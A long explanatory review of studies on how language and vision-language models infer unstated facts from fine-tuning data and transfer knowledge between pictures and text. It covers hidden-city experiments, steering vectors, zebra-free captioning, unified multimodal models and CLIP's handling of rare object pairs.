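GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, including some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It could also invert functions, finding the input from the output, although it was trained only to go from input to output. Language models usually have difficulty reversing facts, and Treutlein and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 managed it here because it already knew how to invert such functions. The models were worse at combining two learned functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the output of another and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two functions.

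The mixture task had no shared name, such as "City 50337", to tie the documents together, and the models had to infer that two functions were involved. They did better than the baseline but poorly in absolute terms. A shared name therefore seems to help a great deal but not be strictly necessary, though the mixture task is also harder in other ways.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models did. On three of them it was no better at the training task, so the gain came from using what it had learned. This is only suggestive evidence about scale, because the two models may differ in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues described the ability as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the question, and doubted that 2024 models would show it in more complex situations that matter for safety.

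### A single vector for the city

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple mechanism for how a model stores a city it has inferred. Its experiments repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. In many cases the correction had almost the same effect on any text, whether a training document or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It added a vector along one fixed line to the model's internal state. Researchers call a vector added in this way a steering vector.

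Wang and colleagues then dispensed with LoRA and trained a steering vector directly. For cities and functions, they added it only where the code name stood in the text:

h(code name) → h(code name) + v

Here h is the model's internal vector at that point, and training could change only v. The model could still answer questions about the hidden city or function. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, which the rest of the network uses for many purposes, and that training finds a v that makes the code name work like Tokyo. The model would then answer questions about the city's country or food correctly without further training.

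This also suggests how separate documents could combine. A document about Toronto moves v slightly towards anything the model treats as 6,000 km from Toronto, and a document about Delhi does the same for Delhi. Only a v that makes the code name behave like Paris would fit all the documents. The documents never have to be in memory together, because each one adjusts the same few numbers. Similarly, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues train only the vectors of newly invented words on facts such as a < b and b < c, then test conclusions such as a < c.

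The same idea applies to cases where narrow training changes a model broadly. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to pick the safe option in made-up scenarios that never labelled the option as safe. The words closest to the resulting vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists another case, in which a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it were living in that century on other topics too. A vector for the period would explain this better than memorised bird names would.

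The single-vector account has problems, however. If training simply found the model's own "London" vector, v should resemble the difference between the vectors for "London" and for the code name, but the similarity was very low. Training again from a different random start gave a different v, so many vectors can apparently have the same effect, and it is unclear what they have in common. The tokens closest to the Tokyo vector were fragments with no connection to Tokyo. For cities and functions, LoRA on all layers learned the training task but almost entirely failed the test questions, while LoRA on one well-chosen layer passed many of them. Wang and colleagues think the restriction to one layer prevents overfitting, which means fitting details of the training data that do not carry over to new questions. A steering vector may therefore be enough for the inference even if ordinary fine-tuning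 does not usually produce one.

### Getting from a stored fact to its consequences

A model that has learned that the number means Paris still needs another step to answer a question about food. Feng and colleagues proposed extractive structures that explain this step. In their account, some components of the network store the new fact, components earlier in the computation look it up, and later ones turn it into an answer, so where the network stores a fact determines how it can use that fact.

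Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. One test was again the question about the language of John Doe's city, Tokyo. In the other, the model learned facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. During fine-tuning they froze some of the layers, so that training could not change them. The mean ranks on the test questions were:

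| Frozen layers | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the stated facts perfectly in every case except the last, so the difference lies in how it uses them. To answer the language question, the model has to reach "Tokyo" early enough to leave layers for getting from Tokyo to Japanese. To answer the mayor question, it first has to get from the temple to Tokyo, so a link from Tokyo to John Doe is useful only in the late layers.

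Feng and colleagues suggest that a model learns such structures when it trains on a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then use the stored fact instead of memorising the consequence. They tested this with sentences containing made-up words, in which each city was paired with an animal. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" was true, for example, so was "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on all the animal sentences before the city sentences were later much worse at inferring a new person's animal from their city than models trained in the opposite order. Both orders contained the same sentences, so what a model can infer depends on the order of its training data as well as the content.

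In a second test, they trained a model on the city sentences and then on the animal sentences. They added the weight changes from the second stage to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that followed from these different cities fell from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, they added the weight changes from training on the animal sentences alone, and the mean rank was 8.38. The second stage had therefore taught the model something general about getting from a city to its animal. The copy also became better at the original animals, which were now wrong, so the second stage had made the model memorise some individual answers too.

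### True and false inferences from one process

The models inferred the animal for Tokyo even though it was arbitrary. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the process behind correct inferences also produces hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They taught five open models where some invented people live and, for a fifth of those people, which language they speak. The models correctly inferred the language of the others. The correct answer had a mean rank between 0.00 and 0.13 among ten candidates, where 0 is best and guessing would give 4.5. The models also learned links with no basis in reality, such as one between the country people live in and the programming language they use. If everyone from France in the training data coded in Java, the models tended to infer that a new person from France did too.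 Mean ranks for this link ranged from 0.15 to 3.63, so the effect was weaker and varied more between models.

Their explanation concerns which weights training prefers when many would fit the data. Take a table of two people, where 1 means that the model connects a person with a statement:

| | lives in Paris | speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training covers everything except x. One might expect the weights to stay as small as possible, which leaves x at zero. This is what happens if training minimises the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which here is √(3 + x²). Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer whose weights form a product of two matrices tends to minimise a different quantity, the nuclear norm. It is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is small when the rows follow a common pattern. For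 x up to 1, it works out in this small table as

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

which is lowest at x = 1. The model fills in that Raul speaks French because this makes his row the same as Alice's. It would do the same if the second column were "codes in Java", since the calculation takes no account of why the two columns go together.

The full theorem gives a lower bound on how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong ones for people like Raul. The bound is √(m_train/m_test), capped at 1, where m_train is the number of people who appear with both statements and m_test is the number who appear with only one. If a fifth of the people are in the first group, the bound is √(20/80) = 0.5. It is above zero even if only one person appears with both statements, which fits the finding that four examples per link were enough for the large models. The proof covers only a highly simplified network and does not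 explain why real models learn true links more easily. Huang and colleagues attribute this to true links fitting what the models had already learned.

Their argument affects how the other experiments should be interpreted. When a model assigns the right invented animal or code to a new case, the researchers score it as correct because they made up the rule, but the same inference might count as jumping to conclusions outside the laboratory.

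### Results on newer models

Experiments since 2024 have varied the task more often than they have repeated it. Evans still uses the city experiment to illustrate the inductive form. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from examples of its behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these styles. The prompt then showed the model answering in one of the styles and asked for its name. GPT-4o inferred the name reliably only for Pangolin. It was less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing examples of Axolotl's style than after seeing none.

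The descriptions still had some effect on what the model learned from other documents, even though it could not reliably name the behaviour. When Imran and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels, the model that already knew the descriptions picked up the style more strongly than one that did not.

Models have improved more clearly at chaining facts from their original training. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, without letting them write out any steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Each of these facts may have appeared many times and in many forms in the original training data. Two facts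 learned in fine-tuning are harder to chain. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that Llama 3 8B failed completely when the two facts came from separate documents, but had some success when they always appeared in the same document.

Mehri and Schütze's study of relabelled facts, in which Paris becomes "crab" because it is in Europe, includes models from 2026 with up to 27 billion parameters. Its analysis of wrong answers fits the idea that fine-tuning builds on structure the model already has. If a model gave Munich the animal for Asia, for example, Mehri and Schütze checked whether a probe of the original model's internal vectors ranked Asia among the three most likely continents for Munich. The probe's top three included the wrong continent in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% after they shuffled the errors at random. The original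 model's own top three answers included it in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors remain unexplained, but the original model's internal arrangement of places predicted them better than its answers did.

### What is different about the crops

Every crop of a photograph comes with that photograph's code, which is also the answer to the test question, so a model can pass by strengthening a single association. The documents about City 50337 share only that number, and the model has to work out which city it stands for before it can answer "Paris".

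The evidence also combines differently. No single distance could identify the city, but each one rules out most of the places that the others allow. A clear crop of a cat's face can be enough to identify the cat, while evidence from ambiguous crops builds up more like evidence from the coin flips.

The steering-vector explanation does not transfer directly to the crop experiment either. In the city task, "City 50337" appears in the question, so training can attach a vector to it that affects all the model's later computation. In the crop experiment, the model has to produce the code, and the question contains a picture or a familiar name, with no new word to attach a vector to. This may be one reason the models did so much worse with names than with pictures, since they had to get from something familiar to the new label, while the city task mostly requires the reverse.

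A closer visual equivalent of the city task would use photographs that each narrow down a place without identifying it. A shadow at noon on a known date gives only the latitude, and a road sign may give only the language. If all the photographs were labeled with the same invented place number, a model could name the city only by combining them.

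## Does what a model learns from pictures carry over to words, and the reverse?

In the crop experiment, models did well when given a whole photograph and much worse when given only its name. To answer from the name, a model has to use something it learned from pictures while processing words. Several groups have tested this ability by leaving a concept out of the captioned images, or by teaching a fact in one modality and asking about it in the other. Some knowledge carries over, but mostly where the model has already trained on pictures and words of the same kind together.

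### Zebras without captions

Gideoni and colleagues tested the zebra case. They froze an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained an adapter between them on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Before training, they removed five concepts from COCO: zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. They dropped every pair whose caption contained one of these words. In case someone had captioned a zebra as a giraffe, they also dropped every pair whose image had a high CLIP similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra". The classifier could recognise all five concepts because they are among the 1,000 ImageNet categories it had trained on.

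One small model built this way writes captions, and another picks the best text for an image, as CLIP does. For a larger test, Gideoni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and added ten more concepts, including violin, flamingo and volcano. They trained three versions, each without five of the fifteen concepts. They replaced LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder, which has probably learned about zebras from captions, with one that had only learned to classify ImageNet pictures. The filtering never removed more than 9% of a dataset. The test used about 100 pictures of each concept, and the models named the concept this often:

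| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

LLaVA's wrong answers show that much of the visual information reached its language model. It described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, an umbrella as a colourful kite, and a zebra as a black and white striped giraffe. The language model also recognised the missing concepts when Gideoni and colleagues asked about them in text, for example by asking which horse-like animal has black and white stripes. A follow-up question about the striped giraffe might therefore have led LLaVA to name the zebra. If so, part of the failure is the familiar difficulty of taking two steps at once.

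The idea for the test came from Molyneux's problem, an old thought experiment about whether a blind person who gains sight could recognise by eye what they had only known by touch. Studies of people who gained sight suggest that they can after a few days. But during those days they can look at many things while holding them, so they get paired examples, which the adapter had for horses but not for zebras.

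### When a linear map reaches a new concept

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with linear algebra. Let v(zebra) be the average of the image encoder's vectors for many pictures of zebras, and let w(zebra) be the language model's vector for the word. The simplest adapter is a linear map T, which has to send each v to the matching w. Because T is linear, applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and then adding the results.

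Suppose that among the picture vectors, v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). Training on captioned horses and stripes teaches T to send v(horse) to w(horse) and v(stripes) to w(stripes). That also settles the zebra, although no zebra was in the data:

T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

The result is correct only if the word vectors obey the same relation, w(zebra) = w(horse) + w(stripes). The general theorem is that a linear map with T(vᵢ) = wᵢ for every concept exists if and only if

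Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

for every choice of the numbers aᵢ. In other words, every linear relation among the first set of vectors must also hold in the second.

Sharing some relations is not enough, as a small example shows:

| Concept | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both columns, because B − A equals D − C in each. But v(D) is four times v(A), so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4) instead of the correct (4, 2). Adding a constant doesn't help, because the second number goes 1, 1, 2, 2 while v rises evenly. The second number is information that v lacks, like the lighting in a photograph whose caption doesn't mention it. A linear map works in the opposite direction, because it only has to drop the second number.

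To see which relations real models share, Gideoni and colleagues took a well-known set of word analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and collected about five to ten pictures for each word. This gave 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For each analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they calculated B − A + C using a model's vectors and checked whether D was among the ten concepts nearest the result. It was in more than 75% of cases for every text embedding model (a model that turns text into vectors) and in less than 45% for every vision model. They conclude that no linear map can align the two kinds of model.

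Their own theorem supports a narrower conclusion. Any relation that holds among a linear map's inputs must also hold among its outputs. Analogies that hold among words but fail among pictures therefore rule out an exact linear map from words to pictures, but not one from pictures to words, which is the direction an adapter maps.

If v(zebra) is not a combination of the vectors in the training data, then training on horses and stripes doesn't determine where the adapter sends it. A correct map may exist, but many other maps fit the training pairs equally well, and learning one of those would produce the same low detection rates.

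The analogies also favour text because researchers compiled them to study word vectors. Some include words that are hard to illustrate with a photograph, such as "unreasonable". Gideoni and colleagues suspect that abstract concepts, countries and cities explain much of the gap. Things that are easy to photograph, such as zebras and pizzas, may therefore fit better than average.

The similarity between ordinary scenes also differs between images and captions. Gideoni and colleagues compared cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two city photographs had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Across all of COCO, the similarities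 from a vision model and a text model typically differed 3.3 times as much as those from two text models, while those from two vision models differed only 1.3 times as much as those from two text models. These differences rule out a map between the modalities that preserves all similarities, but not necessarily a linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others.

### Stronger adapters and leaked captions

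Gideoni and colleagues also tried two more flexible adapters in the captioning model: a small neural network and an attention block, which transformers use to pass information between positions. Detection of the missing concepts was 2.0% and 2.2%, against 1.2% for the linear adapter, which is a single matrix, so the adapter's simplicity was not the main problem. The frozen backbones may explain the low detection rates. The LLaVA runs, in which the language model was not frozen, did best, but they also used a larger model and more data. None of the runs with missing concepts retrained the image encoder.

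The 21.5% for LLaVA could come from real transfer or from guessing, since a model that describes a bathroom will often mention a toothbrush whether or not one is in the picture. When Gideoni and colleagues asked only for the main object and allowed at most eight tokens, the rate was still 19.6%, which makes guessing unlikely. Leaked training data are harder to rule out. An early version of the filter missed the spelling "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs that slipped through made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter about halved the detection rates, but it also removes more pictures that only resemble the concept, such as pies for pizza, and a model could legitimately generalise from those.

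If just 20 captions made such a difference in the toothbrush accident, the failure is severe only for concepts that are almost entirely missing from the paired data. In practice, common objects are rarely missing to that extent.

### People learned from photographs or descriptions

A new fact about familiar properties crosses over much more easily. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people, each with a name and a fixed set of features such as hairstyle, clothes and background. An image generator produced 100 training photographs of each person, and a language model wrote 100 descriptions in the tone of someone describing a friend. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the person's name from either photographs alone or descriptions alone. They tested it on a new photograph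 and a new description of each person:

| Trained on | Correct names from new descriptions | Correct names from new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

The ranges cover three runs in which the models also learned a favourite number for each person. Guessing among the names would be right 1% of the time, so a large part of the knowledge transferred in both directions. Gemma 3 had already learned from captioned images what glasses and pink shirts look like, so a name attached to "glasses, pink shirt, mountains" in text could also apply to a photograph with those features. The zebra models had no such link between words and images for the one thing they had to name.

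More varied training raised the scores without closing the gap. Models that trained on the same photograph of each person in every pass got worse after about 25 passes. Models that saw a different photograph in every pass became nearly perfect on photographs, and their accuracy on descriptions kept rising after that. But at any given accuracy in the modality they trained on, their accuracy in the other was about the same as with less varied training. The versions of Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters also scored higher in both modalities, but the relation between the two scores was the same. Prompting the model to think of what it had learned in the other modality made no significant difference.

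Adding captioned pictures of other invented people to the training data did help. Captioned photographs from COCO had little effect, apparently because the model needed training that connected this kind of picture with this kind of description.

Wen and colleagues also tried to overwrite names that a model had learned from photographs by training it on descriptions of the same people paired with different names. The model then lost many of the original names when tested on descriptions but kept most of them when tested on photographs. If it had stored one link between each person and their name, its answers should have changed in both tests. It seems to have several partly separate routes to the same name, so a developer who removes a fact in one modality cannot assume that it is gone from the other.

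It is unclear whether learning transfers better from pictures to words or from words to pictures. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, it transferred better from pictures to words. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, suggests the opposite. Fine-tuning four models on questions with pictures improved their scores on text questions by only 1.2 to 8.6 percentage points, while fine-tuning on text questions improved their scores on picture questions by more. The models already knew something about the real customs in those questions, so the two results may not be comparable.

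### Models trained on both from the start

The gap might arise because images are added late, after the language model has had most of its training. Unified models are a natural way to test this, because one network learns to process text, interpret images and generate images. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They scored the results against a checklist for each poster. The drawings violated about 6% of the requirements, and the descriptions violated about 45%. For example, the description of the poster for the second Harry Potter film gave Harry a wand instead of a sword.

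Web pages often show a poster next to its title but rarely describe the poster, so the model may have had little text to learn from. OpenAI also hasn't published the model's design. Aerni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Both drew accurate portraits. When asked in text for the same people's eye colour or hairstyle, they did barely better than guessing, even with multiple-choice answers.

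In another experiment, Aerni and colleagues gave invented names to individual shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. The models drew most of the remaining combinations correctly, so they had learned what each name contributes to a picture. They still could not translate the names into ordinary words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, but picked the ordinary word for that place less often than the 25% expected from guessing. A model can therefore combine parts in new ways within one modality without being able to say what the parts are.

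Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested whether extra training can make this knowledge accessible. They taught three unified models facts about invented things only through image generation. For example, the models were trained to draw a certain player's jersey from a prompt that left out the number, 10, which appeared only in the picture. SenseNova-U1 later drew the right number for 88% of the players but gave it in text for none. Across all seven kinds of fact, the models' accuracy in text was 9%, 15% and 20%, where guessing would give 16%. Li and colleagues describe this as partial direct transfer. In their best case, SenseNova-U1 correctly identified the larger of two countries on a map 34 times out of 50 (68%), where guessing would give 25. With about a dozen such comparisons, one result of that size could be luck.

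Linking examples have a much clearer effect. Li and colleagues added text questions and answers for half of the invented things and tested the other half. SenseNova-U1's accuracy on the shapes of badges rose from 20% to 68%, and to 84% when the added examples also included answers in which the model first drew the object. Accuracy on numbers and book titles stayed at zero in all three models. There were only five shapes, so the linking examples could show the model how to get from a drawn triangle to the word "triangle", but a book title in the test half had probably never been the answer to any question. The model seems to have learned the link separately for each value, much like the look-up table that Gideoni and colleagues suspect in adapters. That can't be the full explanation, because colours and counts also have few possible values, and accuracy on them mostly stayed close to chance.

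All these models had their main training before the experiment began. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on computer-generated scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time. In some runs, yellow objects appeared when the model had to draw but never when it had to describe a scene or answer questions about it. Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. Spatial relations, sizes and counts transferred partly from answering questions to drawing, but only counts transferred noticeably the other way.

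Models that had learned to draw a colour or shape could not answer questions about it straight away, but they learned to do so faster than models that had never encountered it. When Han and colleagues trained both groups further on data with the missing colour or shape restored, the models that had previously drawn it had an average accuracy 13 to 27 points higher over the retraining. Training on both modalities from the start therefore does not guarantee transfer, although Han and colleagues found that it gives better visual abilities than adding images late.

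### What unpaired data can contribute

There is also evidence that models benefit from pictures and texts that nobody has matched. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, trained networks on images and unrelated text by passing both through the same layers, and the networks became better at classifying images. The theory behind this treats pictures X and texts Y as two noisy views of one world:

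X = A·θ_c + (factors only pictures show) + noise

Y = B·θ_c + (factors only texts show) + noise

θ_c stands for the factors that both pictures and text depend on. Because the samples are independent, the information they carry about θ_c adds up. For example, if every photograph of a street is taken from the front, a thousand more like them reveal nothing about the back gardens, but a few written descriptions might.

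This is consistent with the zebra result, because the improvement is in classifying images, a task within one modality that doesn't require the network to name anything it has only seen. The theorem also assumes that A and B, which describe how each modality reflects the shared factors, are known in advance. A VLM has to learn this, usually from captioned images. However, Gupta and colleagues report single neurons that respond to the same things in pictures and text without paired training, so a model can learn some of the connection without captions.

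One can also search deliberately for the connection between pictures and words. Someone with two unlabelled maps of the same cities could match the cities by comparing the distances between the points. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) applies this method to the vectors of vision and language models. On small sets of concepts, the matching was highly accurate for most of the models covered. In larger sets, some concepts were in different places in the two modalities and could not be matched reliably. The computation also grows with the fifth power of the number of concepts. The two modalities evidently share some structure, but ordinary VLM training does not include a search for it.

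### Pictures that change how a model reads text

Training on pictures can also improve a model on text-only tasks. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed that Qwen3-VL-8B found 76.0% of the answers in a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from. They reproduced the effect in a small transformer, which was given a list such as "red circle, green triangle", then "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B", and had to identify the red item.

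After training on text with up to eight objects, the transformer was perfect on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones. Buzeta and colleagues then continued the training with images in place of the first list, and later mixed text back in, still with at most eight objects. Accuracy on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

Their explanation concerns binding, the way a model represents which attribute belongs to which object. The text-only model relied on position. If red was third in the list, for example, it retrieved the item linked to the third object. This works only for lists no longer than those in training. In an image, a red circle can be anywhere, so the model has to connect "red" with "circle" by content rather than position. To test this explanation, Buzeta and colleagues copied internal activations from one input into the processing of another, choosing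 inputs for which the two strategies would give different answers. In the final layer, the text-only model relied almost exclusively on position, while the model with visual training relied mostly on content, even when the task was in text again.

Images also take up many more tokens than words, so visual training might have helped just by getting the model used to longer inputs. To test this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens between the words of the text. This alone raised accuracy to 57.5%, which accounts for a large part of the gain. Combining the meaningless tokens with visual training raised accuracy to 83.6%, so the pictures helped beyond making the inputs longer. Whether shuffled or less regular text could provide the same benefit is an open question.

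The evidence from commercial models is weaker. In three generations of Qwen, the vision-language model relied more on content relative to position than the language model did, but the difference was large only in the newest generation, where the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.5. The two models may also differ in training unrelated to images. Training on pictures doesn't improve text performance in general. Han and colleagues found that adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered scores on language tests.

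In Buzeta and colleagues' experiment, the model carried over a way of solving a task, which may be easier to transfer than a fact. The model used the same later layers for the text version of the task and needed the same steps to solve it, so a better method learned from images could apply directly. A fact such as the number on a player's jersey is useful in text only if the model can also recall it from the player's name.

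### Why a name is harder than a picture

Reference-based stitching, in which a model must give a code from the name alone, requires transfer between pictures and words, whereas a test on the whole photograph stays within pictures.

The favourite-number test in Wen and colleagues' experiment is similar. One model learned to give both the name and the number for each photograph perfectly, but when asked for the number that went with a name, it was right only 7% of the time. The crop experiment also requires a step from the word "cat" to a code that the model learned from pictures. It is easier in one respect, because "cat" appears many times in the models' training text, whereas the people's names were new. The mean rank is also a more lenient measure than a count of correct answers.

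Another of Wen and colleagues' models learned to give the name for each photograph and the number for each name. It then gave the correct number for a photograph in 65% of cases, although no training example had paired a photograph with a number. Going from a picture through a name to a label therefore seems much easier than going from a name to a label that the model learned only from pictures.

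Small crops add another difficulty because many show nothing that has a name. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that VLMs match shapes and faces much better when they can name them. When they couldn't, the models relied on unreliable descriptions, even where their internal vectors contained the necessary detail.

If the difficulty lies in reaching the knowledge, a model might reach it by turning the name back into a picture. Li and colleagues tried this after the linking examples by having their unified models draw the object and then use the drawing to answer. GLM-Omni, which had given none of the jersey numbers in text, got 36% of them right this way. The models in the crop experiment write only text, so they can't draw the cat.

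## Do models recognise familiar things in combinations absent from their training data?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers taught a model something invented, such as a code or a name. With ordinary objects, they can instead search a trained model's data for ones that never appear together, then test the model on pictures that combine them. This requires access to the training data, so most of this work uses versions of CLIP trained on public datasets. Two such studies from 2025 reached seemingly opposite conclusions. One found that CLIP easily recombines familiar objects, and the other found that it does poorly on unusual pairs.

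### Objects that never occurred together

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts from two standard retrieval tests, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. In text-to-image retrieval, the model has to find a caption's photograph among all those in the test, and in image-to-text retrieval, it has to find a caption for a given photograph.

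They took 945 nouns from the captions and counted how often each object occurred in the training data. An object counted only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then kept the test items whose objects each occurred somewhere in the training data but never all together in one image-caption pair. The models had learned from different collections, ranging from 3 million to 400 million pairs, so each collection got its own test set.

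The main measure was Recall@10, the share of queries for which the right item is among the model's first ten choices. Recall was about as high on new sets of objects as on known sets when the queries were captions. The difference was slightly larger when the queries were photographs, but recall was still high.

Recall also followed from how common the individual objects were. For a test item with n objects, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of their frequencies in the training data:

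f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a caption mentions a dog, which occurs in 1,000,000 training items, and an accordion, which occurs in 100. The geometric mean of the two counts is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. An ordinary average would be 500,050 and would hardly depend on the accordion. Adding 100 more items with accordions raises the geometric mean to about 14,100, as much as adding a million more with dogs. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur instead of just collecting more data.

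They chose this mean because a simple search engine might first find the pictures that contain a dog and then keep those that also contain an accordion. If the two steps are independent, their success rates multiply. A model that recognises dogs 90% of the time and accordions 50% of the time would recognise both 45% of the time, whether or not it ever saw them together. Recall rose roughly in line with the mean frequency across model designs and sizes, and flattened only where it was already close to 100%. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on 30 million generated images. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to recognise each object independently of the others, even though certain objects often appear together in its training data.

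However, a model can sometimes retrieve the right photograph without using the whole combination. If only one of the 1,000 photographs in Flickr-1K shows an accordion, the model can find it by matching the accordion alone, without the dog. That would be look-up, the lowest step of the ladder. The result is therefore better evidence that CLIP can recognise an object in a new combination than that it represents the combination itself.

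### Unusual pairs

Qu and Xie looked at how strongly two words are associated in the captions of LAION-400M. Their measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. Suppose that "broom" occurs in 1,000,000 of 400 million captions and "dustpan" in 400,000. If the words were unrelated, they would share about 1,000,000 × 400,000 / 400,000,000 = 1,000 captions. If they actually share 8,000, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is ln 8, or about 2.1. With invented counts for two more pairs, the two measures compare like this:

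| Pair | Captions with each word | Captions with both | Geometric mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broom, dustpan | 1,000,000 and 400,000 | 8,000 | 632,000 | 2.1 |
| broom, castle | 1,000,000 and 400,000 | 50 | 632,000 | −3.0 |
| quill, inkwell | 40,000 and 40,000 | 32 | 40,000 | 2.1 |

The geometric mean is the same for a broom with a dustpan and a broom with a castle, because it doesn't measure how often the two words appear together. PMI is the same for the first and last pairs, because it doesn't measure how common the words are. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Qu and Xie add 1 to the count of every pair, which gives a pair that never occurs a very low PMI.

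Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of words in which one word was an ImageNet category and the other was something else that can be pictured. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made an image from the caption. One caption, for example, described a blueberry muffin on a vintage rifle. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then tried to identify the ImageNet category in each image. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the pair's PMI, and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. When they averaged the PMI over all the pairs of words in the caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points.

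A correlation that high can only describe averages over groups of images, because each answer is either right or wrong. The gap between the extremes is 14 points, so the PMI of a pair is a weak predictor of whether CLIP will recognise the object in a particular picture.

Larger models did only slightly better. Across four sizes of CLIP trained on the same data, the gap shrank from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

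The image generator could have caused part of the effect. It presumably also learned from internet pictures, so it may draw rare pairs badly, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. In a second test, they pasted a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs, so the object CLIP had to name was always real. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs edited this way reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but the correlation on the fully generated images barely changed. The model may have learned to cope with pasted pictures without getting better at unusual pairs in general.

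The correlation also held for LLaVA, which gets its image features from CLIP. Qu and Xie averaged the PMI over the words in each question and its answer. The gap was 15 points both on questions about text in photographs (a correlation of 0.70) and on open-ended questions about photographs (0.62). They found similar correlations for the public version of LLaVA, even though its encoder was trained on OpenAI's unpublished data and they calculated PMI from LAION-400M. Pairs that are rare in one large web dataset are apparently rare in others.

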